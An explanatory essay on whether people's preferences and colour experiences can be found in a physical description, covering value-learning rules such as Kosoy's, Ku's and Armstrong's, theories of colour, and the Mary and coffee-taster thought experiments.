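Unlike Charity about desires, this rule does not depend on what the interpreter values. It does assume that some ways of grouping things are better than others, whoever does the grouping. Physics might help to rank them, since its laws refer to mass and charge but not to days of the week. But tea, friendship and status are only distantly related to mass and charge. Someone would have to explain how to rank such properties using physics, or find another basis for the ranking.

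### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, wants to design an AI that reliably learns its user's values and acts on them, so she needs an exact rule for finding those values. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she accepts that any policy fits a utility function that simply rewards following that policy. But she disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that this makes it impossible to ascribe utility functions based on behaviour. She thinks we should also consider how well the agent does according to each candidate function, and how long the function takes to describe.

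The discussion under *PreDCA*, a forum post about her proposal, contains a simple form of the rule:

weight of U = 2^(−K(U)) ÷ (share of random policies that do at least as well as the agent, judged by U)

One rule takes an agent's program and gives every possible utility function U a weight. The weight is 2^(-K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U, divided by the share of randomly chosen policies that would score at least as high on U as the agent does. Each extra bit of description therefore halves the weight, and each halving of the share doubles it. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

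Suppose goal A takes 10 bits to describe, and 1 in 2^10 random policies achieves it as well as the agent does. Its weight is 2^(−10) ÷ 2^(−10) = 1. Goal B takes 25 bits to describe, and 1 in 2^20 random policies does as well as the agent, so its weight is 2^(−25) ÷ 2^(−20) = 1/32. The agent's success at B is more impressive, but B's longer description outweighs this, so A is 32 times as probable.

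The reverse of A gives a low score to everything that A scores highly. It might take 11 bits, so simplicity alone barely distinguishes it from A. But the agent does very badly by the reversed goal, so almost every random policy does at least as well. That share is close to 1, and the weight is about 1/2,048. Kosoy's rule therefore rejects the claim that the mother is trying to harm her children and failing, because almost anything else she might have done would have harmed them more.

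The direction of a single inequality sign expresses the normative assumption that agents are better than chance at getting what they want. The post originally had the sign reversed, so it would have favoured the goals at which an agent was worst. The post was written in terms of utilities, while Kosoy works with losses, for which lower numbers are better. A reader noticed the mistake because he knew what a utility function was supposed to be, but no observation of the agent could have exposed it.

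### What counts as a random policy, and a short description?

A commenter on the post asked how to choose the random policies. Suppose a person faces 2,000 yes-or-no choices in her life, and the shortest program for her behaviour is 1,000 bits long. The goal "do exactly what this person does" then takes about 1,000 bits to specify. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, only 1 random policy in 2^2,000 matches her score on that goal, so the goal's weight is about 2^1,000. Under the rule, her only goal would probably be to behave as she does.

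The remedy proposed in the discussion is to draw policies with short programs more often. Her own policy would then be drawn about once in 2^1,000 times, and the weight of the copying goal would fall to about 1. A sensible goal can have a much higher weight. If it takes 200 bits to describe and only 1 draw in 2^900 scores as well on it as her policy, its weight is 2^700. So Kosoy's rule can reject a pair that simplicity alone could not, although goal A, whose weight is 1, would only tie with copying.

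The result still depends on the language used to measure length. Suppose that in another language goal A takes 20 bits and goal B takes 15, and the shares of random policies stay the same.

| | Bits | Random policies that do as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, first language | 10 | 1 in 2^10 | 1 |
| Goal B, first language | 25 | 1 in 2^20 | 1/32 |
| Goal A, second language | 20 | 1 in 2^10 | 1/1,024 |
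| Goal B, second language | 15 | 1 in 2^20 | 32 |

Goal B is now 32,768 times as probable as goal A, although the agent has not changed. This effect is limited, because changing the language can lengthen or shorten any description by at most a fixed number of bits, which might be 10 here. A change of that size would be trivial if the two goals' weights differed by a factor of 2^700, but it could decide between two plausible accounts of a person.

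Lewis's natural properties would help if we could identify them. We could then require a language with short names for them, so that "tea" is shorter than "tea until 2200 and mud afterwards".

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy doubts that we can ascribe any particular utility function to a rock, but hopes that the answer becomes stable for agents that are very good at pursuing their goals. She conjectured that if two computable utility functions make the same policy ideal, they agree in the long run, apart from differences that could not affect the policy. According to a later note, this is false as stated, though other versions might be true. The conjecture also concerned a perfect agent with known beliefs. For real people, the rule would have to find the beliefs as well, and a change in the beliefs could be offset by a change in the wants, as in the umbrella example.

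People's imperfections cause a further problem, which another commenter on *PreDCA* illustrated with happiness. Let U1 measure happiness by certain chemical states in the brain, and let U2 measure the happiness that people would value if they were much wiser. A world of drugged brains in vats would score highly on U1 and badly on U2. An ordinary person can't create such a world, so her behaviour may serve both about equally well. U1 is probably simpler, so the rule would give it more weight. If she really wants what U2 measures, the rule would therefore misidentify her utility function.

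Kosoy also has a plan for starting from physics instead of from a program. Another part of her theory is meant to identify which computations a given universe is running. We would check whether each sequence of computations is an agent and, if so, work out its utility function. The complete procedure would take a hypothesis about the universe and return the agents in it, which is the kind of rule that Porter's opponents need. It would also have to settle whether a person's inputs and outputs are the light on her retina and the movements of her muscles, or signals at the edge of her brain. Kosoy says she does not know how this would work for humans.

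### Ku's route through the brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI relies less on outward behaviour. Like Lewis, Ku starts with an ideal amount of information. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* supposes that we have unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. The procedure has four main steps:

1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes and best compresses its behaviour.
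2. Work out what the states of this algorithm are about.
3. Work out the brain's "rational utility function", which is the one it would reach if it made better decisions and avoided unrelated distortions of its values.
4. Combine everyone's rational utility functions into one goal for an AI.

For the second step, Ku suggests that the states of the simplest minds are only about their own sensations. We should say that a state is about something in the outside world only when doing so better explains the brain's workings and behaviour. For example, a woman with a heavy cold cannot smell her coffee, but still expects it to keep her awake. We can explain this better if her thoughts are about the coffee, which causes both the smell and the alertness, than if they are only about the smell.

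The first step rules out some of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. A planner that always outputs the same policy and ignores all rewards might compress a woman's behaviour well, but its structure would not match that of a brain in which signals about different dishes compete. The reversed account of her is harder to exclude by structure because it changes only the names of the parts. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a brain's algorithm must take the mathematical form of a decision algorithm. Ku can therefore exclude the reversed account if a decision algorithm is defined as one that chooses whatever has the *highest* expected utility. On that definition, a number that the brain minimises is not a utility. The assumption that people pursue what they want would then be part of the definition.

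The third step needs a more contentious assumption. In the discussion, a reader asked Ku how anyone could tell which changes to a person's values are distortions. Ku appealed to higher-order decisions, which are decisions about what to value or how to decide. If a smoker decides she would be better off without her liking for cigarettes and manages to lose it, the change seems to come from her own values, as it would not if she lost the liking through a blow to the head. But in Dai's agent, the master rewrites the slave's goals. We could call this a higher-order decision by a single agent or a distortion that one agent forces on another, and the definition of a utility function does not determine which description is correct.

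Chalmers takes up a similar problem for artificial minds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to interpret an AI system's inner workings in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. An ideal method would keep a running log of all such attitudes. Researchers who find a mechanism in the system must still determine whether it amounts to a belief or a desire, and what its content is. Chalmers looks for help with this in philosophical theories of what gives mental states their content, as well as in engineers' methods of looking inside networks.

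### When is an interpretation consistent?

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and colleagues study the more modest question of when we can consistently interpret a physical process as an agent with beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes this as a study of "as-if" agency. Inspired by Dennett, it tries to define mathematically what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent. It takes no position on whether a "true" agent would have to meet further conditions.

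To see what consistency requires, imagine a box with a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 whenever a red ball comes out of a hidden urn, and goes down by 1 whenever a green ball does. We could interpret the counter as a belief about whether the urn is mostly red or mostly green. Suppose this interpretation includes the assumption that three quarters of the balls are red in a mostly red urn, and one quarter in a mostly green one. A red ball should then triple the odds that the urn is mostly red, and a green ball should divide them by three. If we read a count of n as odds of 3^n to 1, the counter always changes as probability theory requires. If the counter sometimes jumped when no ball had appeared, this reading would be inconsistent.

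But we could just as consistently suppose that the proportions are two thirds and one third. A red ball should then double the odds, so a count of n means odds of 2^n to 1.

Suppose the box rings a bell to announce a mostly red urn whenever the count is at least 1. At a count of 0, the odds are even and the bell is silent, so a false alarm must be worse for the box than a correct announcement is good. At a count of 1, the odds are 3 to 1 on the first reading and the bell rings, so a false alarm can be at most three times as bad as a correct announcement is good. On the second reading, it can be at most twice as bad. Consistency therefore limits which beliefs can go with which goals, but it does not determine the box's beliefs or its goals.

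The test assumes that a belief should change in line with the laws of probability and that an action should be the best one given the belief. Even Dennett's lectern passes it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead proposes a measure of how strongly a system is directed towards a goal. We can apply the measure to a known utility function or to a class of candidates, but somebody has to choose the candidates.

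Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues that scientists in different fields already choose different descriptions of the same behaviour. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism without a nervous system that can find the shortest way through a maze to food. Control theorists would describe it as a set of feedback loops, each pulling a stretch of the organism towards a set point. Developmental biologists see regions of the organism pursuing their own goals and coordinating with one another. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it has goals at all, because it has no working memory and no representation of what it is looking for. Hallgren thinks that each description compresses the behaviour in a way that suits certain predictions, and that none of them is simply wrong. This disagreement is tolerable for slime moulds because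 nobody has to make decisions based on what a slime mould wants.

### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

Armstrong concluded from his theorem that we should add normative assumptions openly, rather than give up on inferring preferences. He has proposed a programme for synthesising a utility function from a person's partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison she makes within her own mental model of a situation, which usually leaves out most of the world. For example, she may imagine people laughing at her speech, imagine them applauding it, and find the first worse. The programme would collect many such comparisons, weight them, use her preferences about her own preferences to settle some of the conflicts, and combine the results into a single utility function.

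This programme does not require people to have a utility function already, but there can be more than one way to make their preferences consistent. The woman choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Suppose we somehow establish that these preferences have strengths of 3, 2 and 1. One way to make them consistent is to drop the weakest, which leaves box 1 first, box 2 second and box 3 last. Another is to change all three by the same amount. The gaps in utility around the circle must add up to 0, but these add up to 6, so we take 2 off each, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. Box 1 still comes first, but boxes 2 and 3 are now equal.

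Both methods are reasonable, but they give different answers about whether she would mind getting box 3 instead of box 2. If she has a view on how to resolve such conflicts, we could follow it. Otherwise, whoever runs the synthesis has to pick a method. The resulting utility function is then partly a decision about how to treat her, so it would be misleading to call it a discovery about what was already in her head.

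### Is "preference" like "temperature"?

Porter could point out that each of these rules adds something to the physical description. His opponents can reply that physicists do the same with temperature. Nobody could work out the temperature of a gas from a list of its particles without knowing that temperature is connected with the average energy of their motion, but we don't conclude that temperature is a matter of interpretation. Lewis compares the everyday theory of persons to a scientific theory that introduces new terms. "Belief" and "desire" are defined by their place in the everyday theory, which also includes the empirical claim that human beings generally have states that fit those definitions.

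This reply is convincing for the assumption that people tend to pursue what they want. If someone says that the mother wants to harm her children, although this "want" reliably makes her protect them whatever she believes, we can answer that they are no longer using the word in its ordinary sense. The reversed account matches every neuron, but the state it labels a desire does not do what desires do. To reject the account, we need to know what "want" means, but we don't need to share the mother's values or have any others.

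Kosoy uses a different comparison to defend ascribing values to people. She notes that the sun's centre of mass is not perfectly well defined either, because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun. Astronomers use the concept anyway, because the vagueness makes no difference to their calculations. She adds that when we ask which AI we ought to build, we already assume that we have more or less definite values, so it makes sense to answer within a model in which we do.

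Porter could accept most of this. Assuming that people have values does not tell us which values they have, and the comparison with the sun holds only when reasonable choices lead to nearly the same answer. Astronomers who draw the edge of the sun slightly differently will still put its centre in almost the same place. But two interpreters of the chocolate bidder may agree about every neuron and still disagree about whether the random number biases her, and only the one who thinks it does would ignore the number when buying chocolate on her behalf.

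The other assumptions are also harder to defend as part of the meaning of "want". Someone could understand the word and still reject Charity about desires, Ku's line between distortion and growth, or a particular way of merging conflicting preferences. People who disagree about these things are usually disagreeing about how to live or how to treat others. For these assumptions, Porter's claim that extracting preferences depends on a value system looks right.

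The two kinds of assumption conflict in Lewis's example of a thief who steals things she has no use for, at great risk, and wishes that she didn't. Rationalization favours saying that she wants to steal, since she keeps doing it, while charity favours saying that she doesn't, because we think nobody ought to want this. Lewis compares her case to terms in physics whose definitions are not quite precise. A physicist can make such a term precise by choosing whichever definition is more convenient, but a friend who has to decide whether to keep her out of shops can't choose between these two answers for convenience.

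## Where is colour in a physical description?

Colour is not the wavelength of light, even if we consider only the surface of a tomato and leave aside anyone's experience of it. Physicists can measure how a tomato reflects light, so surface colour may seem much easier to find in a physical description than anyone's preferences. When Porter asked in *Consciousness* where the colours were, one commenter answered, as many people would, that colour is the wavelength of light and that "blue" is our label for a certain range of frequencies.

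### Why a colour is not a wavelength

Colour vision depends on three kinds of cone cell in the retina. Each kind responds to a wide band of wavelengths, but one responds most strongly to long waves, another to medium waves and the third to short waves. A cone responds more when it absorbs more light, whatever the wavelength, so a bright light of one wavelength can have the same effect on it as a dimmer light of another. In effect, the rest of the visual system receives only three numbers for each patch of light.

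Suppose a yellow light of a single wavelength produces responses of 10 in the long-wave cones, 8 in the medium-wave cones and 0 in the short-wave cones. A red light produces 6, 1 and 0, and a green light produces 4, 7 and 0. If we shine the red and green lights on the same spot, the responses add up to 10, 8 and 0. The mixture therefore looks exactly like the yellow light, although it contains no light of that wavelength. Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they look the same but consist of different wavelengths. Television screens use metamers to show yellow by mixing red and green light.

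Surfaces can be metamers too. A jacket and a pair of trousers may match under shop lamps but clash in daylight, because their dyes reflect different wavelengths. Some colours don't correspond to any single wavelength, including brown, which another commenter on Porter's post mentioned.

People with normal colour vision also disagree about what they see. When asked to adjust a light until it looks pure green, with no hint of blue or yellow, some choose a wavelength of about 490 nanometres and others choose about 520. Suppose Ann's pure green is at 490 and Ben's is at 510. A light of 500 nanometres will look slightly yellowish to Ann and slightly bluish to Ben. Both pass the usual tests for colour blindness, and their eyes differ only in ordinary ways, such as how much pigment they contain. A complete physical description would include the light and both pairs of eyes, but it is hard to see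 how it could settle which of them is right.

### Is the tomato really red?

The philosophers Alex Byrne and David Hilbert think a surface's colour is a type of reflectance, which is the proportion of light the surface reflects at each wavelength. For example, a tomato might reflect 50 per cent of long-wave light, 8 per cent of medium-wave light and 5 per cent of short-wave light. These proportions are the same in sunshine and lamplight, which helps explain why the tomato keeps looking red even when the light reaching our eyes changes a lot. Because of metamers, red has to be a large collection of different reflectances that look alike to humans. Many birds have four kinds of cone and would group surfaces differently. But a complete physical description would cover human eyes as well as tomatoes, so someone could use it to work out which reflectances humans group together as red.

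This is the kind of rule that Porter's opponents needed for preferences, and it has a similar weakness. A surface can't be both pure green and bluish green, so if it looks pure green to Ann and bluish to Ben, one of them is misperceiving it. Byrne and Hilbert accept this, and also that we may never know whether it is Ann or Ben. Their critics find it hard to believe in a fact about the surface that no study of the surface, the light or the observers could reveal. We could let the majority decide, much as Lewis interprets one calculator by looking at others of the same model. But people's choices of pure green are spread over a range, and any standard based on them would shift as the population changed.

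An older view is that redness is a disposition to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. A tomato in a closed cupboard is still red on this view, just as a glass is still fragile when nobody drops it. Levine (1998) explains in *Physicalism and objective colour* that objects really are coloured on this view, but their colours depend on facts about us. He also reports C. L. Hardin's objection that there is no principled way to say which observers and conditions are normal. A printed photograph of a tree trunk looks brown at arm's length but looks like a pattern of coloured dots under a magnifying glass, and neither viewing condition is obviously the right one.

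Paul Boghossian and David Velleman add that the definition may be circular. If "red" means "disposed to look red", then to look red is to look disposed to look red, which doesn't tell us what red is. A defender can avoid this by saying that red things cause a certain kind of experience, but must then describe that kind without using the word "red".

Jonathan Cohen avoids choosing between Ann and Ben by treating colours as relative to perceivers and circumstances. On his view, the light is yellowish green for Ann and bluish green for Ben, just as a tree can be to the left of one person and to the right of another. He argues that only prejudice would favour one of them. However, a tomato's redness doesn't look like a relation to anybody. The view also makes it difficult to say that anyone is ever wrong about a colour, since a tomato that looks brown under a street lamp really is brown for people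 looking at it there. Cohen's defenders can say that "red" usually means red for people like us in ordinary light, but then they again need something like the idea of normal conditions.

Other philosophers think redness is a simple property of the tomato's skin that physics omits, and that we learn what it is just by looking. This fits the way colours appear better than the other views do. But the tomato's reflectance already explains why long-wave light reaches the eye, so it seems we would see the tomato in the same way without the simple redness. Defenders may answer that the redness could still affect what we see, just as a river can flood a town even though its water molecules exert all the force. But a river consists of water molecules, while the simple redness is supposed to be something more than the physical properties of the tomato's skin.

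Finally, perhaps nothing in the world is coloured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Galileo, Newton and Maxwell among the physicists who believed something like this, and Maxwell thought it "almost a truism" that colour is a sensation. Hardin defends a modern version, as do Boghossian and Velleman, who think that we project qualities of our own visual experience onto objects. They can explain why tomatoes look red by appealing to reflectances, eyes and brains, without supposing that any tomato *is* red. On this view, almost everything people say about the colours of things is false. Colour vision could still be useful, because a shopper can pick out ripe tomatoes as long as their reflectance is reliably linked to how they look to her.

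On Hardin's view, according to Levine, there are colour experiences but no coloured objects. The difficulty is then to find those experiences in a physical description of the person looking at the tomato. The dispositional and relative accounts explain an object's colour by the experiences it produces, so on these accounts we can find surface colour in a physical description only if we can find the experiences there. Even Byrne and Hilbert, who locate colour in the surface, leave open what it is like for someone to see it.

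### What is the red thing?

Porter's question in *Consciousness* was about the experience, not the tomato. If reality is nothing but particles in space, and neither the particles nor the space is red, what is the red thing? We can set out his argument in three premises:

1. When someone has an experience of red, something is red.
2. According to physics, there are only particles in space (or something similar, such as fields), and none of it is red.
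3. No arrangement of things that are not red can produce redness.

Porter concluded that physics as we know it is incomplete. He anticipated the reply that "red" and "green" are just words, which different cultures apply differently. He agreed, but thought this concerned only how people classify shades, and that the individual shades exist however we group them.

An obvious objection to the third premise is that a sweater consists of threads that are not sweaters. Porter answered that he could see how arranging atoms could produce a sweater's size and shape, but could not see even in principle how it could produce redness. He compared it to trying to reach −1 by adding positive numbers. A commenter replied, only half seriously, that some mathematicians and physicists assign the value −1 to the endless sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … If we call the sum s, everything after the first term is twice the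 whole series, so s = 1 + 2s, which gives s = −1. This is a good reason not to rely on a strong feeling that something is impossible. But the running totals 1, 3, 7 and 15 move further from −1, and the result depends on giving "sum" a wider meaning. Porter suspected his opponents of similarly widening the meaning of "red".

Porter had defended the first premise in an earlier post, *How to think like a quantum monadologist*, where he insisted that "Something somewhere is green." Commenters objected that an explanation of temperature need not contain anything hot, and that no part of a violin is a violin. He replied that physicists who explain temperature explain the cause of our sensations of heat, whereas he was asking about the sensation itself.

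Another commenter questioned whether an experience can be blue at all, arguing that jeans are blue because of how they affect people who look at them, whereas an experience of blue doesn't reflect light or look like anything to an onlooker. Someone else suggested that grammar misleads us. If English had a verb "to bluep", meaning to experience blue, we would say that a woman looking at the sky was blueping, and nobody would ask where in her head the blue thing was. Porter thought that children could learn such a word only if they already had the concept of blue, and that something would still be blue whatever verb we used.

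Porter's critics have the stronger case here. If a tomato looks red to a woman, it doesn't follow that something inside her is red, just as she can be afraid of a ghost that doesn't exist. The British philosopher U. T. Place called this kind of inference the phenomenological fallacy in 1956. But Porter can give up the first premise and still have an argument. Even if nothing in her head is red, it is *like something* for her to see red, and the list of her particles doesn't seem to include this either.

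Everyone has a small blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but we don't normally notice it. One of Porter's critics imagined creatures who see a black disk there. One of them demands that physicists explain this disk, which has no mass and follows him everywhere. The physicists can fairly reply that there is no disk, only a gap in his retina. Porter answered that a hallucinated colour is still present in the experience. The physicists have explained why the creature thinks there is a disk, but they would have to say more to explain what it is like for him to see one.

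### Is there any chess in Deep Blue?

Several readers of *Consciousness* answered Porter with a question about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody who took it apart would find a "chess thing" among the circuits. There is only a regularity in what the machine does, which we can describe briefly if we have the concept of chess. Perhaps a person's experience of colour is a regularity of the same sort.

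Porter considered this a different kind of question. People can give symbols and machines a meaning by convention, so he wanted to ask where the chess is when two people play before asking how much of it is in the computer. His point has some force, because people can agree to let a bottle top stand in for a lost pawn, but they can't turn a pain into an experience of red by agreeing to call it one. But the comparison doesn't depend on convention. Chess is defined by its rules, and someone who knew them and knew how Deep Blue's circuits worked could find out that the machine follows them. The disagreement is about whether seeing red can also be defined by what a system does. If functionalists are right that it can, the comparison with chess is fair, but the example of Deep Blue can't show that they are right.

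The first commenter on the post offered a definition of this kind. He wrote that "blue" refers to a property of our internal representations, and that blue exists just in the sense that there are things the brain puts in a certain class. When someone else says that a thing is blue, he can check whether his own brain would classify it the same way. Blue can exist in this sense without a blue thing in physics, just as a library can have a fiction section without a "fiction thing".

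Another commenter developed an idea of Gary Drescher's, which compares colour experiences to the generated symbols used in some programming languages. A program can create a new symbol that is guaranteed to differ from every other. It can then check whether two symbols are the same, but it can learn nothing else about them. If the brain used labels of this sort for "red" and "blue", people would easily tell them apart but couldn't say what makes red red, which is roughly our situation.

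Porter denied that experiences are indescribable, and pointed out that we can arrange colours by hue, saturation and intensity. Orange is between red and yellow, whereas a generated symbol is no closer to one symbol than to another. Functionalists can meet this objection by giving the symbols positions in a three-dimensional space. They would then explain how the brain compares colours as well as how it tells them apart. This would not answer Porter's other objection. He accepted that some pattern of firing might have the right causes and effects, so that blue light produces it and it leads people to talk about blue. But he could not accept that the pattern *was* the blue, because he thought the two were nothing alike.

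### The charge of unnoticed dualism

Some people identify blue with a pattern of neural firing. When Porter asked them where the blue was, many said that blue is how it *feels* to have your neurons firing in that way. He called this "dualism that doesn't notice it's dualism". A physical description of a neuron includes the ions that pass through gates in its membrane and the electric fields around it, but no feelings. In his view, anyone who says that the firing also feels like something has added a further property and become a property dualist like Chalmers. A commenter who rejected most of Porter's post agreed with him about this. He wrote that some people who think of themselves as reductionists explain experience as what certain algorithms feel like from the inside, and that this is dualism if they stop there. Another reader replied that it was hard to see how anyone could avoid giving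 that explanation at some point, or what a better one would look like.

The charge is fair against someone who thinks that the firing causes or accompanies a feeling, but not against someone who thinks that the firing and the feeling are the same thing. A new word need not introduce a new property. A chemist who tells us that the H2O in a glass is water isn't saying that the glass contains water in addition to H2O. But the chemist can also explain why H2O is liquid, clear and good to drink, and that explanation lets us see why H2O counts as water. Nobody has given a similar explanation of why a pattern of firing should count as an experience of red rather than green, or as an experience at all. People who identify the firing with the feeling may be right, but they are asking us to accept the identity without such an explanation.

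Porter also wanted to identify experience with something physical, but by reinterpreting the physics rather than the experience. He thought physicists know how things affect one another but not what they are in themselves. To illustrate this, he supposed that everything a person sees at one moment is a disk with a shade of colour at every point. Three numbers, for hue, saturation and intensity, specify each shade, so a mathematical function that assigns three numbers to each point of the disk would describe the whole visual experience. Such a function might one day appear in a successful theory of the brain, and a physicist could understand all the equations without realising that they were about colours. Porter thought we should then say that the theory had been about the experience all along, rather than that the experience is really a set of numbers. He called this view "reverse monism".

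It would give experiences a place in the physical world without treating them as something extra. But his own version requires each conscious mind to be a single physical entity held together by quantum entanglement, and he offered no experimental evidence for this. He admitted in *How to think like a quantum monadologist* that he would have to turn about a dozen pieces of hand-waving into definite claims before he had a theory.

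### Dennett and the coffee tasters

Porter thought that the only other choice was to "do a Dennett" and deny that anything is blue. Some commenters protested that Dennett had never denied that colour exists, so Porter quoted a passage from Dennett's book *Consciousness Explained*. In it, Dennett tells an imaginary opponent called Otto that there is no private shade of homogeneous pink in his mind. When Otto talks about his pink, he is really referring to a complex of dispositions he has, such as the associations and reactions that a pink object sets off in him. Dennett keeps the word "pink" but denies that it names one of the private qualities of experience that philosophers call qualia.

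Dennett's reasons are clearer in his paper *Quining Qualia* (1988), which tells the story of two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn. Both used to love the taste of the coffee they work with, but neither enjoys it any more. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his preferences haven't changed, but that something has gone wrong with his perception, so the coffee tastes different. Dennett argues that neither man can be sure he is right just by attending to his experience. Chase's memory of the old taste, for example, may have shifted along with the taste itself. Yet people who believe in qualia usually say that we know them directly and can hardly be mistaken about them.

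Dennett's two tasters, Chase and Sanborn, resemble the planners and reward functions of Armstrong and Mindermann. Chase and Sanborn may behave the same way, but each explains his behaviour by a different division between what he experiences and how he reacts to it. Dennett concludes that there may be no fact about where the division lies.

One of Porter's readers reported something similar about black. He described the luminous black of a painting by Pierre Soulages, the shiny black of his coffee cup, the matt black of his telephone, and the black he saw when he closed his eyes. He couldn't find a single feeling of blackness common to them all. Porter had asked his critics to describe their experience of colour, and this reader answered with dispositions and labels.

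Porter replied to Dennett in an imaginary letter, arguing that appearances are real. Even if an apple appears to someone when no apple is there, the appearance exists. He granted that people can be wrong about their experiences, though not as wrong as Dennett supposes. This seems a reasonable answer to the coffee story, which shows that people can misjudge whether a taste has changed over several years, but not that the coffee has no particular taste for Chase as he drinks it this morning. Dennett would reply that once we have listed everything Chase can notice, remember and do because of the coffee, we have described how it tastes to him. Porter's only answer is that this obviously leaves something out, which is not obvious to people like Dennett.

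### What does Mary learn?

Frank Jackson saw this difficulty long before the discussion on LessWrong. In *Epiphenomenal qualia*, Jackson (1982) wrote that nothing physical captures the smell of a rose, and that physicalism is therefore false. He thought this argument was perfectly good but wouldn't persuade anybody who didn't already accept its premise, so he looked for premises that more people would grant.

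The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* traces this idea to C. D. Broad, who in 1925 imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill and the ability to see the structure of atoms. The archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But Broad thought the archangel could not predict its smell unless somebody told him or he smelled it himself.

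Jackson first imagined Fred, who sees one more colour than the rest of us. We might find out that Fred's cones respond differently to some red light, and trace the effects through his brain, without learning what the extra colour is like. If surgeons later gave us eyes and brains like his, people would be excited to find out. Jackson's second and more famous example is Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room with a black-and-white television. She learns everything physical there is to know about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and concluded that there must be more information than the physical information she already had.

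The word "information" hides a step. The argument needs Mary to know every physical *fact* before her release and to learn a new fact afterwards. If so, the new fact cannot be a physical one. Philosophers who want to avoid this conclusion disagree about where to stop it:

| View | What happens when Mary first sees red | The claim it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | She recognises what she had already worked out | She learns something |
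| New abilities | She can now imagine, remember and recognise red | What she learns is a fact |
| New acquaintance | She meets an experience that she had only known about | What she learns is a fact |
| Old fact, new concept | She knows a familiar physical fact in a second way | New knowledge of this kind requires a new fact |
| Incomplete textbooks | She learns a physical fact that no lecture could teach her | Complete physical knowledge covers every physical fact |
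| Dualism | She learns a non-physical fact | None of these |

Porter didn't discuss Mary in his posts, but his view belongs in the fifth row. He thought that physicists describe the world's structure but not its inner nature, part of which we know from our own experience. Mary's textbooks would then be incomplete even about the physical world. The encyclopedia describes this view as a minority position.

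Dennett holds the first view. He imagines that Mary's captors try to trick her by giving her a bright blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system and can tell which effect is happening. He thinks we find this hard to believe only because we picture someone who knows a great deal about colour, instead of someone who knows everything physical about it. He may be right that our intuitions are unreliable here, but Mary could pass the banana test by noticing which reactions she was having and still be surprised by what blue looks like.

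David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed that Mary gains only abilities. A person can read every book about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle, and nobody concludes that there are non-physical facts about bicycles. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that this view reverses the order of explanation, since Mary can imagine red *because* she now knows what it is like. If that is right, the original question of whether she has learned a fact remains open.

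The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin makes the question more precise with a variant of the story, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Marianna also grows up in a black-and-white room. Before she is allowed outside, she sees red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no sky. Someone shows her four slides, coloured red, blue, green and yellow, and she wonders which has the colour that other people see when they look at a clear sky. She can already imagine, remember and recognise all four colours, so she has the abilities Lewis mentioned, but she still doesn't know the answer.

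A physicalist can use this example too. Suppose Marianna scans her own brain while she looks at each slide. One slide puts her brain into the state that she knows the sky produces in other people. If the same brain state always goes with the same experience, she can work out that the sky looks to them the way this slide looks to her. Before the scan, she lacked a connection between two ways of thinking about that brain state, one learned from textbooks and one gained by being in it.

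This is the idea behind the fourth view in the table, which most physicalists hold in some form. The encyclopedia compares Mary to a man called John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice, and has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam, and a complete map of the world with everyone's position marked on it would not help him see that he is there himself. When he realises that *he* is in Amsterdam, he gains knowledge he can act on, but many philosophers would say he hasn't learned a new fact about where anybody is.

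A more popular comparison is with Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly and later learns that Clark Kent can fly, which is the same fact because Clark Kent is Superman. But *Knowledge Argument* (2011) objects that Lois learns many new facts when she discovers who Clark is. One of them is surely that the man in glasses at the next desk is also the man in the cape. She had two ways of thinking about him because he has two sets of features, and she had never connected them. If Mary's case is similar, her brain state must have a second feature that lets her recognise it from the inside, and a dualist will say that this feature is non-physical. The physicalist's best answer is that Mary doesn't need another feature to recognise the state, just as John doesn't need to notice anything special about himself to think "I".

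This answer preserves physicalism by allowing that the physical facts determine what red is like for Mary, even though she could not deduce it from them while she was in her room. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to read colour experience off a physical description. Jackson later argued that physicalists cannot give this answer, because they must hold that the mental truths can be deduced from the physical ones.

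### Jackson changes his mind

In 1982, Jackson combined the story of Mary with the belief that only physical things affect the physical world. It follows that qualia have no physical effects. On this view, brain processes produce both the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry of "It hurts", but the hurtfulness doesn't cause the cry. Jackson compared this to a Western in which Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and John Wayne's head jerks back. The first image seems to cause the second, but the projector and the film cause both. He also considered the objection that evolution would not have given us qualia if they did nothing. He replied that the weight of a polar bear's coat is no use to the bear, but a warm coat is bound to be heavy. Qualia might likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes.

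These replies show the view is coherent, but it has a strange consequence for Mary. When she sees a tomato and says "So that's what red is like", the quality of her experience does not help cause her to say it. She would have said the same words even if the quality had been missing. The same is true of everything Jackson wrote about qualia. Porter rejected this kind of view because he thought conscious beings could not notice and talk about their experiences if those experiences had no effects.

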